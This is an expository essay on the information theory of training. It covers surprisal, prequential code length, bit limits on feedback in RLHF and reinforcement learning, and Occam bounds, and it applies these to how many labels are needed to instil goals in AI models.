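In an example small enough to work out completely, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111. A parity function checks a fixed set of positions in the string and outputs 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. There are 16 ways to choose which positions to check (including none), so there are 16 parity functions. The target function checks the first and third positions.

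The labeller labels 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, in that order. Each string has a single 1, so its label is 1 if the target checks that position and 0 otherwise. The four labels are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

The first learner knows that the target is one of the 16 parity functions and gives each a weight of 1/16. Half of them check the first position, so the learner gives the first label a probability of 1/2, and the surprisal is 1 bit. Each of the first four labels halves the number of remaining functions. After those four labels, which total 4 bits, the learner has identified the target and predicts the other 12 labels with certainty.

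The second learner gives equal weight to all 2^16 (65,536) possible functions from the 16 inputs to a binary output. It also gives each of the first four labels a probability of 1/2, so the labels again have a total surprisal of 4 bits. But 4,096 functions remain, one for every way of filling in the other 12 outputs. Exactly half of them output 1 on any given unseen input, so the learner still guesses at chance and will do so until it has seen all 16 labels.

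The third learner splits its prior weight equally between these two views, with half spread evenly over the 16 parity functions and half spread evenly over all 65,536 functions. The target is in both groups, so its prior probability is a little over 1/32. Both views give each of the first four labels a probability of 1/2, so those labels don't change the balance between them. On the fifth input, the parity half gives the true label a probability of 1 and the other half gives it 1/2, so the learner gives it 3/4, which is a surprisal of 0.42 bits. That label shifts weight towards parity, and the next three labels have surprisals of 0.26, 0.15 and 0.08 bits. The total for the last 12 labels is almost exactly 1 bit.

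| Learner's prior | Target's prior weight | Surprisal of the first 4 labels | Chance of predicting the fifth correctly | Surprisal of all 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 16 parity functions | 1/16 | 4 bits | 100% | 4 bits |
| Uniform over 65,536 functions | 1/65,536 | 4 bits | 50% | 16 bits |
| Split between the two | about 1/32 | 4 bits | 75% | about 5 bits |

(The fourth column gives the probability that the learner assigns to the true label.)

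The four labels had the same format, entropy and surprisal for all three learners. The learners differed in how much remained to be learned, which the prior alone determines. In each row, the final total equals log₂(1/p), where p is the target's prior weight, as the identity implies.

If the target isn't a parity function, the ranking changes. The first learner gave the target no weight, so it eventually sees a label it considered impossible, which leaves its version space empty. The second learner still needs 16 bits, and the third needs 17. For example, if the fifth label is the first to contradict parity, the third learner had given it a probability of 1/4, so that one binary label has a surprisal of 2 bits. The learner then rules out parity, and each of the remaining 11 labels has a surprisal of 1 bit. Allowing for both possibilities adds 1 bit whether or not the target is a parity function,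 which is small compared with the 11 bits it saves over the second learner when the target is one.

The result also depends on which inputs the labeller chooses. Every parity function outputs 0 on 0000, so the label for that string gives the first learner no information. Once that learner has seen the labels for 1000 and 0100, the label for 1100 adds no information either, because it follows from the other two. The labels for four inputs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, identify the target only about 31% of the time. More generally, Haussler and colleagues prove that when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed source and the target is drawn from the learner's prior, the expected information in the next label never increases as labels accumulate.

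### One label worth ten bits

The one-bit limit in the theorem behind premise 1 applies to an average. Haussler and colleagues state that a labelled example yields "on average, at most 1 bit", where the average is over targets drawn from the learner's own prior. A developer usually has one particular target in mind, and the limit need not hold for that target.

Suppose the learner gives the target hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024, and on a certain input the target outputs "yes" while every other hypothesis outputs "no". The learner then expects "yes" with a probability of 1/1,024. If the labeller answers "yes", the surprisal is 10 bits, and this single binary label identifies the target by ruling out every other hypothesis.

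This is consistent with the average. Before the label arrived, the learner expected a "no" with probability 1,023/1,024, and a "no" would have conveyed about 0.0014 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, the label was expected to convey only 0.011 bits.

The example extends to 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each with its own input on which it alone outputs "yes". A labeller who works through these inputs in order might give 512 "no" labels before reaching the target's input. Those labels supply 1 bit by halving the version space, and the "yes" then supplies the other 9. If the target's input comes first, one label supplies all 10 bits. If it comes last, the labeller needs 1,023 labels, all of them "no". The total is always 10 bits, but the number of labels ranges from 1 to 1,023.

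Under the learner's prior, binary labels are unlikely to convey many more bits than there are labels. A fixed list of N inputs has at most 2^N possible label sequences. Each sequence that conveys at least N + k bits has probability at most 2^(−(N+k)), so together these sequences have probability at most 2^(−k). The learner should therefore assign a probability of at most about one in a million to gaining 20 or more bits beyond the number of labels. If this happens, the learner's prior was probably a poor guide to what the labeller wanted.

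*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example to correct the belief that a binary label can never provide more than one bit. In the example, one label rules out all but one of m hypotheses, removing log m bits of uncertainty. The example is correct, but the paper wrongly states that the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis can be as large as log m even when the label's entropy is small. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so for a binary label it is at most 1 bit, whereas the surprisal of the label that arrived can reach log m. The paper's formal proposition also requires that exactly one hypothesis fits the label and that the m hypotheses are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both conditions can hold only if there are as many hypotheses as possible labels,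 which for a binary label means two.

Averages and particular cases also diverge when the learner's prior differs from the real distribution of targets. Haussler and colleagues show that the expected total surprisal is then the entropy of the labels under the real distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the learner's prior over label sequences. Suppose a developer picks one of two goals by tossing a coin, and the learner's prior gives each a probability of 1/1,024. The developer's choice has an entropy of 1 bit, but the learner needs 10 bits of surprisal to identify the goal, because it had put nearly all of its probability on goals the developer would never pick.

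### Labels with errors

If a labeller answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently on each question, a binary label can convey at most 0.53 bits on average, the figure calculated earlier for two equally likely goals. This limit holds however many goals the learner considers, and only a question that splits the learner's hypotheses evenly reaches it. At that error rate, 50,000 comparisons convey at most about 26,550 bits. The 10% rate is invented, and a higher one would reduce the total, down to zero at 50%.

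The accounting identity gains a term. With errors,

total surprisal = log₂ 1/P(t) − log₂ 1/P(t | y) + Σ log₂ 1/P(yᵢ | t)

where the new term is the surprisal that the labels would have for someone who already knew the target. It never stops growing. After 50,000 labels, it is about 23,450 bits, and none of that is information about the target. The total surprisal can therefore exceed the target's code length many times over while the learner's knowledge of the target stands still.

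Errors also slow down the parity learner. After it sees labels for the same four inputs, the function that agrees with all four has a posterior weight of 0.9^4, or 66%, compared with 100% when there were no errors. Seven labels can't be enough to identify the function, because they convey at most 3.7 of the 4 bits on average. Even with hundreds of labels, the learner only approaches certainty.

Asking several people the same question yields more information than asking one person, but it is an inefficient use of labels when good new questions are available. Three independent answers to one evenly balanced question convey 0.86 bits, compared with 0.53 for a single answer, while one answer to each of three unrelated questions conveys 1.59 bits in total. Repetition also can't correct a mistake that all the annotators share, since their labels are then accurate labels for a different goal.

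The learner must also allow for labelling errors. If it assumes there are none, it will permanently rule out the target the first time the labeller makes a mistake. Sporring notes that a single contradictory label need not eliminate a target if the learner's model of the labeller allows for errors.

### Inputs chosen by a teacher

So far the inputs have come from a list, and only the labels have carried information about the target. But a teacher who knows the target can use that knowledge to choose the inputs. The choice then carries information too, which is left out when we count one bit per binary label.

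In the example of the 16 parity functions, a learner might know that the teacher always presents the string whose 1s mark the positions that the target checks. If the target checks the first and third positions, the string is 1010. This learner identifies the target as soon as it sees the input, so the input supplies 4 bits. The label, which is 0, supplies none because the learner can already work it out. For a learner that treats 1010 as an ordinary input, the input alone supplies no information about the target, and the label supplies 1 bit, leaving eight possible functions.

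The 10-bit label changes in the same way. If the learner knew that the teacher always asks about the input on which the target stands alone, the question would reveal the target and the "yes" would be no surprise. The same 10 bits would then come from the question instead of the label.

A learner that reads meaning into a teacher's choices can also be misled by them. Suppose the parity learner assumes the helpful teacher, but the inputs are random. For the target above, one input in 16 leads the learner to the right function. Eight give a label that the learner had ruled out, so it can tell that something is wrong. The other seven lead it to a wrong function with no sign of the error. Sporring reports the same risk for learning algorithms that model why the teacher picked an example, which can lose the benefit of doing so if the real teacher differs from the assumed one.

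There is some evidence that real teachers behave differently from the ones developers assume. Developers of programs that outline objects in images often test them with simulated clicks in place of a person pointing out errors. RClicks, a project Sporring describes, collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulation. Programs needed about 5 to 29% more clicks to reach the same accuracy under this simulation than under the conventional one. This work concerned correcting single images, not lasting learning, but it suggests that a plausible guess about how people give feedback can be noticeably wrong.

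A missing correction is even harder to interpret. If someone corrects three errors in an image and leaves the rest alone, the rest may be correct, or the person may not have checked it. Sporring warns against treating a missing correction as approval.

How much this matters for preference data depends on who picks the inputs. When a program samples pairs of answers and sends them to annotators, the annotators contribute only their labels. A person who writes a prompt to illustrate a subtle distinction also contributes information through the choice of prompt, if the training method can use it. Standard training on comparisons treats the inputs as given, so it probably doesn't use most of that extra information.

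### Measuring surprisal during training

Nobody can write down a neural network's prior over goals, but one can still measure the surprisal of its training labels. The method is prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Before the network trains on a label, record the loss on it. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so with logarithms to base 2 it is the surprisal in bits. (Most software uses natural logarithms, in which case one divides by 0.693.) Then train on the label and move to the next. The sum is

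L = Σ log₂ 1/pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network after training on the first i − 1 labels. The order of these steps is essential. A loss recorded after training on the label would mostly reflect the network's memory of it.

The sum is the length of a message that Alice could send to Bob. Suppose Alice has the inputs and labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Both have the same initial network, training code and random seed. Alice sends the first label using a code based on the network's prediction, which gives shorter codewords to labels the network assigned higher probability. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies of the network on it in the same way. They repeat this for each remaining label. At the end Bob has all the labels and the trained network, although Alice sent no weights.

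Retraining after each label is often too slow, so researchers retrain after each block of labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) encode the first block with a code that treats all labels as equally likely, then train a model on that block and use it to encode the second. They then train on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses blocks that grow exponentially and trains a new network from random weights at each block boundary. In ordinary training, where the network processes one batch at a time, the losses from the first pass through the data already provide the sum, as long as each batch's loss is computed before the network updates on that batch.

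*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measures this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With ten possible labels, the answer format can carry up to 3.32 bits per label, or about 199,000 bits for the 60,000 training images. The digits occur about equally often, so the entropy of the dataset is nearly as high. One network's prequential code was only 4,100 bits long, about 0.07 bits per label, because most of the labels were predictable to a network that had already seen some of the others. Using the format's capacity would have overstated the surprisal by a factor of almost 50.

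Part of the total surprisal may be noise that no amount of training would remove. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the finished network's loss on new examples, multiplied by the number of training labels, and call the remainder the excess description length. In an invented example with 50,000 comparisons, the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.6 bits over the first 10,000 and then stays there. The total surprisal is 32,000 bits. The finished network's loss on 50,000 new comparisons would total 30,000 bits, so the excess is 2,000 bits, compared with a format capacity of 50,000. The excess is essentially the area between the loss curve and its final level, which Finzi and colleagues use as a rough estimate of epiplexity.

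Excess description length separates learning from memorising because it subtracts the finished network's loss on new examples from the prequential total. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) instead examines the gap between the prequential total and the number of bits the finished network needs for the same training labels, which does not separate the two. Suppose a network has memorised 50,000 coin flips. It needs almost no bits to reproduce them, so this gap is about 50,000 bits. But the network does no better than chance on new flips, so its excess description length is about zero, or negative if memorisation has made it overconfident.

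A small excess can still hide a change that people care about, because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a rule's contribution to the average depends on how often it applies. A rule that saves 1 bit on each label it affects but affects only one input in a thousand lowers the expected loss by 0.001 bits. Conversely, they warn that the loss can fall quickly when the network has learned nothing about the task, since it may spend its first examples learning the format of the answers, such as that each begins with "The answer is". They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

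These totals describe a network together with its training procedure. The procedure assigns a probability to every possible sequence of labels, so the prequential code is a valid code and its length is a true surprisal. But gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, is not Bayesian updating. A network trained this way may forget earlier labels or learn slowly from clear evidence, and then the total can exceed the target's code length under any prior one might reasonably attribute to the network. The total also changes with the learning rate and the order of the data, so comparisons between two networks mean little unless the researcher holds these choices fixed.

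In RLHF, the method suits the reward model, which predicts people's choices, better than the language model. The reward model trains directly on labelled comparisons, so a developer who logs its losses can calculate how improbable the labels were under its predictions. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores for its answers, so it has no human labels to predict. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised training and leave reinforcement learning and preference optimisation to later work.

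## How many outcomes a set of labels can select among

The surprisal measures do not apply to the part of RLHF in which the language model has no human labels to predict, but a simpler count does. Labels affect a trained model only by changing what happens in training, and n binary labels have only 2^n possible combinations of values. These facts give a correct version of the bit-counting argument that requires neither a prior nor a description length for anyone's values.

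### The bound

Suppose that only the labels in a training run can vary, while the inputs, initial weights, algorithm, random seed and everything else are fixed. The final weights are then a function of the labels. There are 2^n possible strings of n binary labels, and each string produces one set of final weights, so the labeller can produce at most 2^n different trained models. If each label has k possible values, the limit is k^n.

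The proof still works if a program picks each input after seeing the earlier labels. The possible runs form a tree with the first input at the root. Each label leads down one of two branches to a definite next input, so there are at most 2^n endpoints after n labels.

The labels from 50,000 comparisons can select among at most 2^50,000 models, a number with 15,052 digits. Someone who has the fixed parts of the run needs only the labels to reproduce any one of these models, so each has a conditional description length of at most about 50,000 bits, however complex it is.

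Suppose a developer wants to be able to instil any one of M goals, and no trained model can satisfy two of them. Training on n labels can instil at most 2^n of the goals, so the developer needs at least log₂ M labels. If the goal the developer wants is equally likely to be any of the M, training succeeds with probability at most 2^n/M. With ten fewer labels than log₂ M, this limit is about one in a thousand, and a better learner or a faster computer can't raise it. A random seed can't raise it either, because the limit holds for every seed and therefore for the average over seeds.

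The correct quantity to compare with n is log₂ M, where M is the number of alternatives the developer must be able to choose between, however long their descriptions are. The crude argument instead uses K, the length of a description of human values.

Choices made outside the labels, such as a teacher's choice of inputs, also add to the total. A developer who trains with 1,000 different seeds and keeps the model that seems best adds at most 10 bits of selection.

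We cannot tell from the bound whether any of the reachable models is good. A learner that ignores its labels becomes the same model for all 2^n strings. A learner that is too weak for the task might become any of 2^n different models, all useless. Every reachable model might also be acceptable, in which case the developer needs no labels.

Even when some choice of labels would produce a good model, honest labelling may not produce it. If the inputs are fixed and each has a definite right answer, an honest labeller can give only one string of labels, and that string leads to one model. The labeller can get a different model only by deliberately mislabelling some inputs.

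### Rewards in place of labels

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks. Each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm then makes similar attempts more or less likely. The tree covers this case too. Fixing the seed determines the initial model's first attempt. The training algorithm then updates the model in one of two ways, depending on whether the attempt passes or fails, and each updated model's next attempt is also determined. After n pass-or-fail rewards, there are at most 2^n possible models. If the model reads web pages or runs programs during its attempts, what it reads or computes can also affect the final model, but whoever gives the rewards still has only n binary choices.

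Language models are a good test of how much so few choices can achieve. Developers now train them heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as math and coding problems. One attempt, called an episode, may contain many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and often receives a single pass-or-fail grade. During pretraining, by contrast, the model predicts every token of existing text and receives the correct token as feedback each time.

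### Estimates of bits per token and per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning. A vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens allows about 16 bits per token. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and knowing the context reduces it to about 3 for most of pretraining. For reinforcement learning, he took an episode of 10,000 tokens as typical of early reasoning models, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics. That gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take people an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per episode, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information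 than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

Ord checked the 3 bits against GPT-4, which he took to have about 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 10^13 tokens of training text. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has 3 bits of storage per token, and he was surprised by how closely the figures matched. The match depends on counting every bit of a parameter as usable. In experiments that measured how much networks can memorise, the capacity was about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 only 0.2 bits per token. Even at that lower figure, the gap between the two kinds of training remains very large.

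The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added that the information in one attempt depends on how often the model succeeds. Let p be its pass rate. Someone who shows the model the right answer gives it the answer's surprisal, log₂ 1/p bits. A pass-or-fail grade gives it, on average, only the entropy of the result:

H(p) = p log₂ 1/p + (1 − p) log₂ 1/(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from being shown the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
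|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel also argued that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that starts without pretraining would then spend nearly all its training at pass rates where a grade provides almost no information. He inferred that reinforcement learning works only on models that pretraining has already made fairly good, and that this is why it seems to bring out abilities they already had.

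The last row of the table is misleading because it implies that a competent model learns more from a grade than from the answer, when anyone who knows the answer can work out the grade. This happens because the middle column gives the surprisal of one particular answer, while the right-hand column averages over passing and failing. If we average both over the learner's own uncertainty, the answer never conveys less information than the grade. The comparison is still valid at low pass rates, which Patel's argument depends on.

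*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small home experiment in which a simple network had to memorise one number out of 100. The network needed 2 episodes when it was given the number and 129 when it was told only whether its guess was right. The gap is so large because feedback in reinforcement learning shows only whether the model's own attempt was good, so each guess tests a single candidate, as in the example of the 1,024 hypotheses. Feedback on the first guess conveys just 0.08 bits on average.

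Richer feedback can select among more outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which can carry 3.3 bits, with 1,024 tokens of written advice, which could carry 17,600. The second figure is the format's maximum capacity. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token on text, and at that rate the advice would have a surprisal closer to 1,000 bits. If a language model with fixed weights and a fixed seed writes the advice without new input from a person, the advice doesn't increase the number of outcomes people can select among, though it may still make training much more efficient.

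Ord cautioned that his numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than they allow from either kind of training. Some information is also more useful than other information. Whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters. Reinforcement learning had clearly worked despite supplying little information, and Ord guessed that the scarcity limits a model's breadth. DeepMind's game-playing systems, for example, reached superhuman skill at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. He expected language models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to improve on the tasks developers trained them for and to surprise people less often on other tasks.

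### One bit per episode, and an experiment on small updates

If a training run supplies little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines published in September 2025, tested this. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and the width of the thin matrices is called the rank. At rank 1, the add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters.

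That model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 training matched the best accuracy of full training to within the noise. In a larger run with a Qwen model on harder problems, full training and add-ons of different sizes gave nearly identical learning curves. With both methods, the models began to backtrack and check their own work. In supervised training, where the model learns to predict every token of example answers, small add-ons fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

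This matches the prediction from the bit count, but it is a weak test. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 add-on could hold 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards could supply.

Thinking Machines also gave a proof of the one-bit claim. Developers usually train language models by policy gradient. The update after each attempt is a direction that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. The direction depends only on the model and the attempt, so, given the training so far, only the advantage can carry information about which reward function the developer is using. If the advantage can take B values, the update conveys at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, even if it alters billions of weights. If the model never succeeds, the advantage is always the same and the update conveys nothing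 about the reward function.

They warn that the claim may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learns to predict how its environment responds could extract much more information from an episode. But the extra information would be about the environment, and a binary reward would still select between only two branches of the tree.

### A 26-byte update

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried far smaller updates in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method generates fixed random matrices and trains only the few numbers that set how much of each to mix into the model. Layers can share these numbers, so the whole update can shrink to a single parameter. With 13 parameters of 16 bits each, the update is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with this update raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.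 With 120 parameters, it reached 95%.

The training set had 7,500 problems, and the model made four attempts at each in each of three passes. That comes to 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits of reward. But 208 bits can take only 2^208 values, so at most about 4 × 10^62 trained models were possible whatever the rewards had been. The size of the update was a much tighter limit than the number of rewards. (An update this small also permits unusually strong guarantees about new problems, which PAC-Bayes bounds make precise.)

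The 208 bits describe the change to the model for someone who already has the model and the random matrices. They do not describe how to reason, and without the other 7.6 billion parameters they could not be used even to add two numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Their results give some support to this. In a second set of experiments, which took its baseline from earlier work, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scored 91.8%. If the untrained model can score 88% under one set-up and 76% under another, much of the 15-point gain may have come from a change in how the model presented its answers.

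The gains on harder problems are more impressive. Across six mathematics benchmarks in the second set-up, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. This was about two thirds of the improvement from full training, which reached 55.2%.

The number of trained parameters needed depends heavily on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed smaller updates. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and experiments with random rewards strengthen that suspicion. Their tests covered only mathematics, so they don't establish that 26 bytes would be enough to change what a model aims at.

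Supervised training did much worse at the same size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. The proposed explanation is that a worked answer doesn't mark which parts matter, so the model has to store incidental wording along with the method. A reward carries fewer bits, but over many attempts, features that lead to success keep earning reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

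### Why so few bits can achieve so much

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, generalized this idea in July 2026. He at first found Ord's reasoning persuasive, but was then puzzled that it seemed to imply the opposite of what happens. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from rarely succeeding at a task to nearly always succeeding within a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes ten updates bring a clear gain.

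DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, made 512 attempts per update. At no more than one bit per attempt, ten updates of that size could supply up to 5,120 bits, almost 25 times as many as the 13-parameter update could hold. There is a paradox only if one assumes the rewards must supply the whole skill.

Millidge speculates that the efficiency comes from what the bits are about. Pretraining supplies a huge number of bits about the next token, but few of them bear on whether the model will solve a given problem. A reward supplies at most one bit, but that bit concerns success. In his terms, reinforcement learning has less information but a higher signal-to-noise ratio than pretraining, though he has not measured either ratio. His main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, tends to work less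 well than rewarding them, although imitation supplies far more bits from the same text. The comparison in Morris and colleagues is consistent with this account but not conclusive, because their supervised models imitated supplied answers rather than their own.

He still accepts Ord and Patel's arithmetic. Rewards can move a model only a short way from where it starts, so they could not teach it a language from scratch. He also uses this to explain "mid-training", in which developers train a model on text that resembles the intended tasks before rewarding it. The extra text makes some early attempts succeed and leaves the rewards less distance to cover.

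Ord and Millidge both expect models to have uneven abilities. Ord attributes this to a shortage of information, while Millidge attributes it to developers rewarding only a few kinds of task. One could test these explanations by giving two models the same number of rewards, one on a narrow set of tasks and the other on a very broad set. If Millidge is right, the second model should improve broadly. Neither Ord nor Millidge reports such an experiment.

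When Millidge calls the bit "all signal", he assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants and sets aside the problem of misspecified rewards. That is a large assumption for someone trying to instil a goal, because the same efficiency would help training select a model that pursues a flawed reward.

### Agreement between many parties on many objectives

A theorem about communication offers another way to count the necessary bits. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that assigns a number to every possible state of a task. Each agent starts with its own prior and some private knowledge of the state, and the agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed once their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε, with probability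 above 1 − δ. The agents are perfectly rational and can compute without limit, so any difficulty comes from communication alone.

The theorem states that there are objectives, states and priors for which every method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. To prove it, Nayebi constructs a hard case. For each objective, every agent privately holds a whole number drawn evenly from a long range, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers, suitably scaled. Take two of the agents. If one sends t bits about its number, at most 2^t messages are possible, and each still leaves a wide range of values for the number. To reduce the disagreement to ε, t has to be about log₂(1/ε), give or take a small constant. With ε at 0.01, this is roughly 5 bits. The numbers for different objectives are unrelated, so the cost recurs for every objective.

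Nayebi then adds up the bits over all pairs of agents, which is where N² comes from. This step seems to count the same messages several times. Suppose 1,000 agents each send their number, rounded to 17 bits, to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends everyone the total in 27 bits. All of them now agree on the objective to within 0.01, after about 44,000 bits of communication. Adding up over pairs gives about 2.5 million bits. The N² would be right if each pair had to reach agreement over a separate channel. With one person and one AI there is only one pair, so this objection doesn't affect the dependence on M.

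At 5 bits per objective, 50,000 comparisons would cover at most about 10,000 objectives, and a requirement of ten million bits corresponds to two million objectives. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes that people must reduce the number of objectives or set priorities among them. That follows if M is very large and the objectives are as unrelated as the numbers in the proof, but the theorem guarantees only that some hard cases exist. People's values overlap a good deal, so someone who knows how a person feels about cruelty to dogs can make a good guess about how that person feels about cruelty to horses. Marklund and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness because its rewards are independent.

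### Whether pretraining escapes the bound

In an online discussion of Nayebi's results, one reader suggested that the number of bits matters less if most of the learning happens in pretraining. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, but a model with the right pointer could deduce almost all of them from the training text, so people would have to supply only the pointer.

The reply was that pretraining doesn't evade the bound. A pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses, and building that index means resolving the same ambiguity earlier, so somebody has to supply the bits at some stage. The reader agreed that this was obvious, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text come to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, so some bits are much easier to supply than others.

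The reader's figure is generous. At 1 bit per token, the text would supply only 3 × 10^13 bits, but that is still 600 million times as many as 50,000 comparisons supply. If the text counts as part of the communication between people and the model, the theorem applies, and there are easily enough bits to satisfy it. If the text doesn't count, it belongs to the model's prior, and the theorem's hard case is of little relevance to a model whose prior already relates one human value to another. The bound doesn't show in either case that feedback after pretraining has to be long, or that the text contains the right information, which the reader only assumed.

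The reply also conflates two kinds of ambiguity. In the theorem, M is the number of separate quantities on which the parties must agree, and the number of bits they need grows in proportion to M. Selecting one of M candidates that a model already represents takes only log₂ M bits, as in the example of the million stored concepts. Selecting one of two million candidates would therefore take about 21 bits, not ten million, provided that training on the labels selects the right one.

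## Occam bounds: from code length to number of labels

Predicting most labels correctly is a weaker aim than selecting the right goal, and statistical learning theory offers a guarantee for it. If a hypothesis has a short code and agrees with many labels, it will probably agree with most new labels too. This guarantee, called the Occam bound, relates the number of labels to description length, so it might seem to supply what the crude argument lacks.

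### Preferences as a prediction problem

A source produces pairs of answers, each with a label for the answer a person preferred. A hypothesis takes a pair and predicts its label, as the reward model does in RLHF. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with the label on a new pair from the same source. We can count how often the hypothesis disagrees with m labels the source has already produced, but we can't observe its error directly.

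This set-up does not refer to a true goal. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that it therefore also covers noisy problems, where the same input can receive different labels. An error of 5% means that predictions differ from people's labels on 5% of new pairs, regardless of why people chose those labels.

### Hypotheses that fit by luck

A single hypothesis with 10% error, chosen before anyone looks at the labels, matches each label with probability 90%. It therefore matches all of 100 independent labels with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a hypothesis chosen this way does match all 100, we have good reason to think its error is below 10%.

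But a learner considers many hypotheses and keeps one that fits. If a million hypotheses each have an error of 10%, about 27 would fit all 100 labels by luck, so a perfect fit would be weak evidence of accuracy. With 200 labels, the chance that any of them fits every label is below one in a thousand.

The general argument has two steps. A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε fits m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). And the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. In a class of |H| hypotheses, the probability that any hypothesis with an error above ε fits every label is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for m gives

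m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class that fits this many labels has an error of at most ε. Aaronson (2011) stresses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that m grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, and so in proportion to the number of bits needed to name one of its members.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987) built a theory of learning on this argument in *Occam's razor*. They showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also an efficient method of learning to predict.

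### Weighting hypotheses by code length

The formula above treats all hypotheses alike and gives no guarantee for an infinite class. Langford's tutorial proves a weighted version that removes both limits. Each hypothesis is assigned a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. If a hypothesis's codeword is L bits long, its bound is allowed to fail with probability at most δ × 2^(−L), so the limit is higher for hypotheses with shorter codewords. By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^(−L) sum to at most one, so the failure probabilities sum to at most δ.

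A hypothesis whose error exceeds (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m fits all m labels with probability at most δ × 2^(−L), which is exactly its allowance. The union bound then gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m labels satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

(The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms.)

For a code of 1,000 bits and a δ of 0.01, the numerator is about 697.75. Dividing it by 0.05 gives about 13,955 labels, which guarantee an error of at most 5%. An error of at most 1% takes five times as many, about 69,775. Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only about 184 labels to the first figure.

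| Code length of the hypothesis | Labels for an error of at most 5% | Labels for an error of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 231 | 1,154 |
| 1,000 bits | 13,955 | 69,775 |
| 3,600 bits | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 million bits | 139 million | 693 million |

(All rows use a δ of 0.01.)

Replacing (1 − ε)^m with e^(−εm) loosened the bound slightly. Without that step, the error is at most 1 − 2^(−(L + log₂(1/δ))/m), which falls below 50% exactly when m is greater than L + log₂(1/δ). With a δ of 0.01, log₂(1/δ) is about 7, so this takes about 7 more labels than the code has bits. This is the closest the theory comes to the crude comparison of N with K, though L is the length of the hypothesis the learner returns, while K was the length of what people value.

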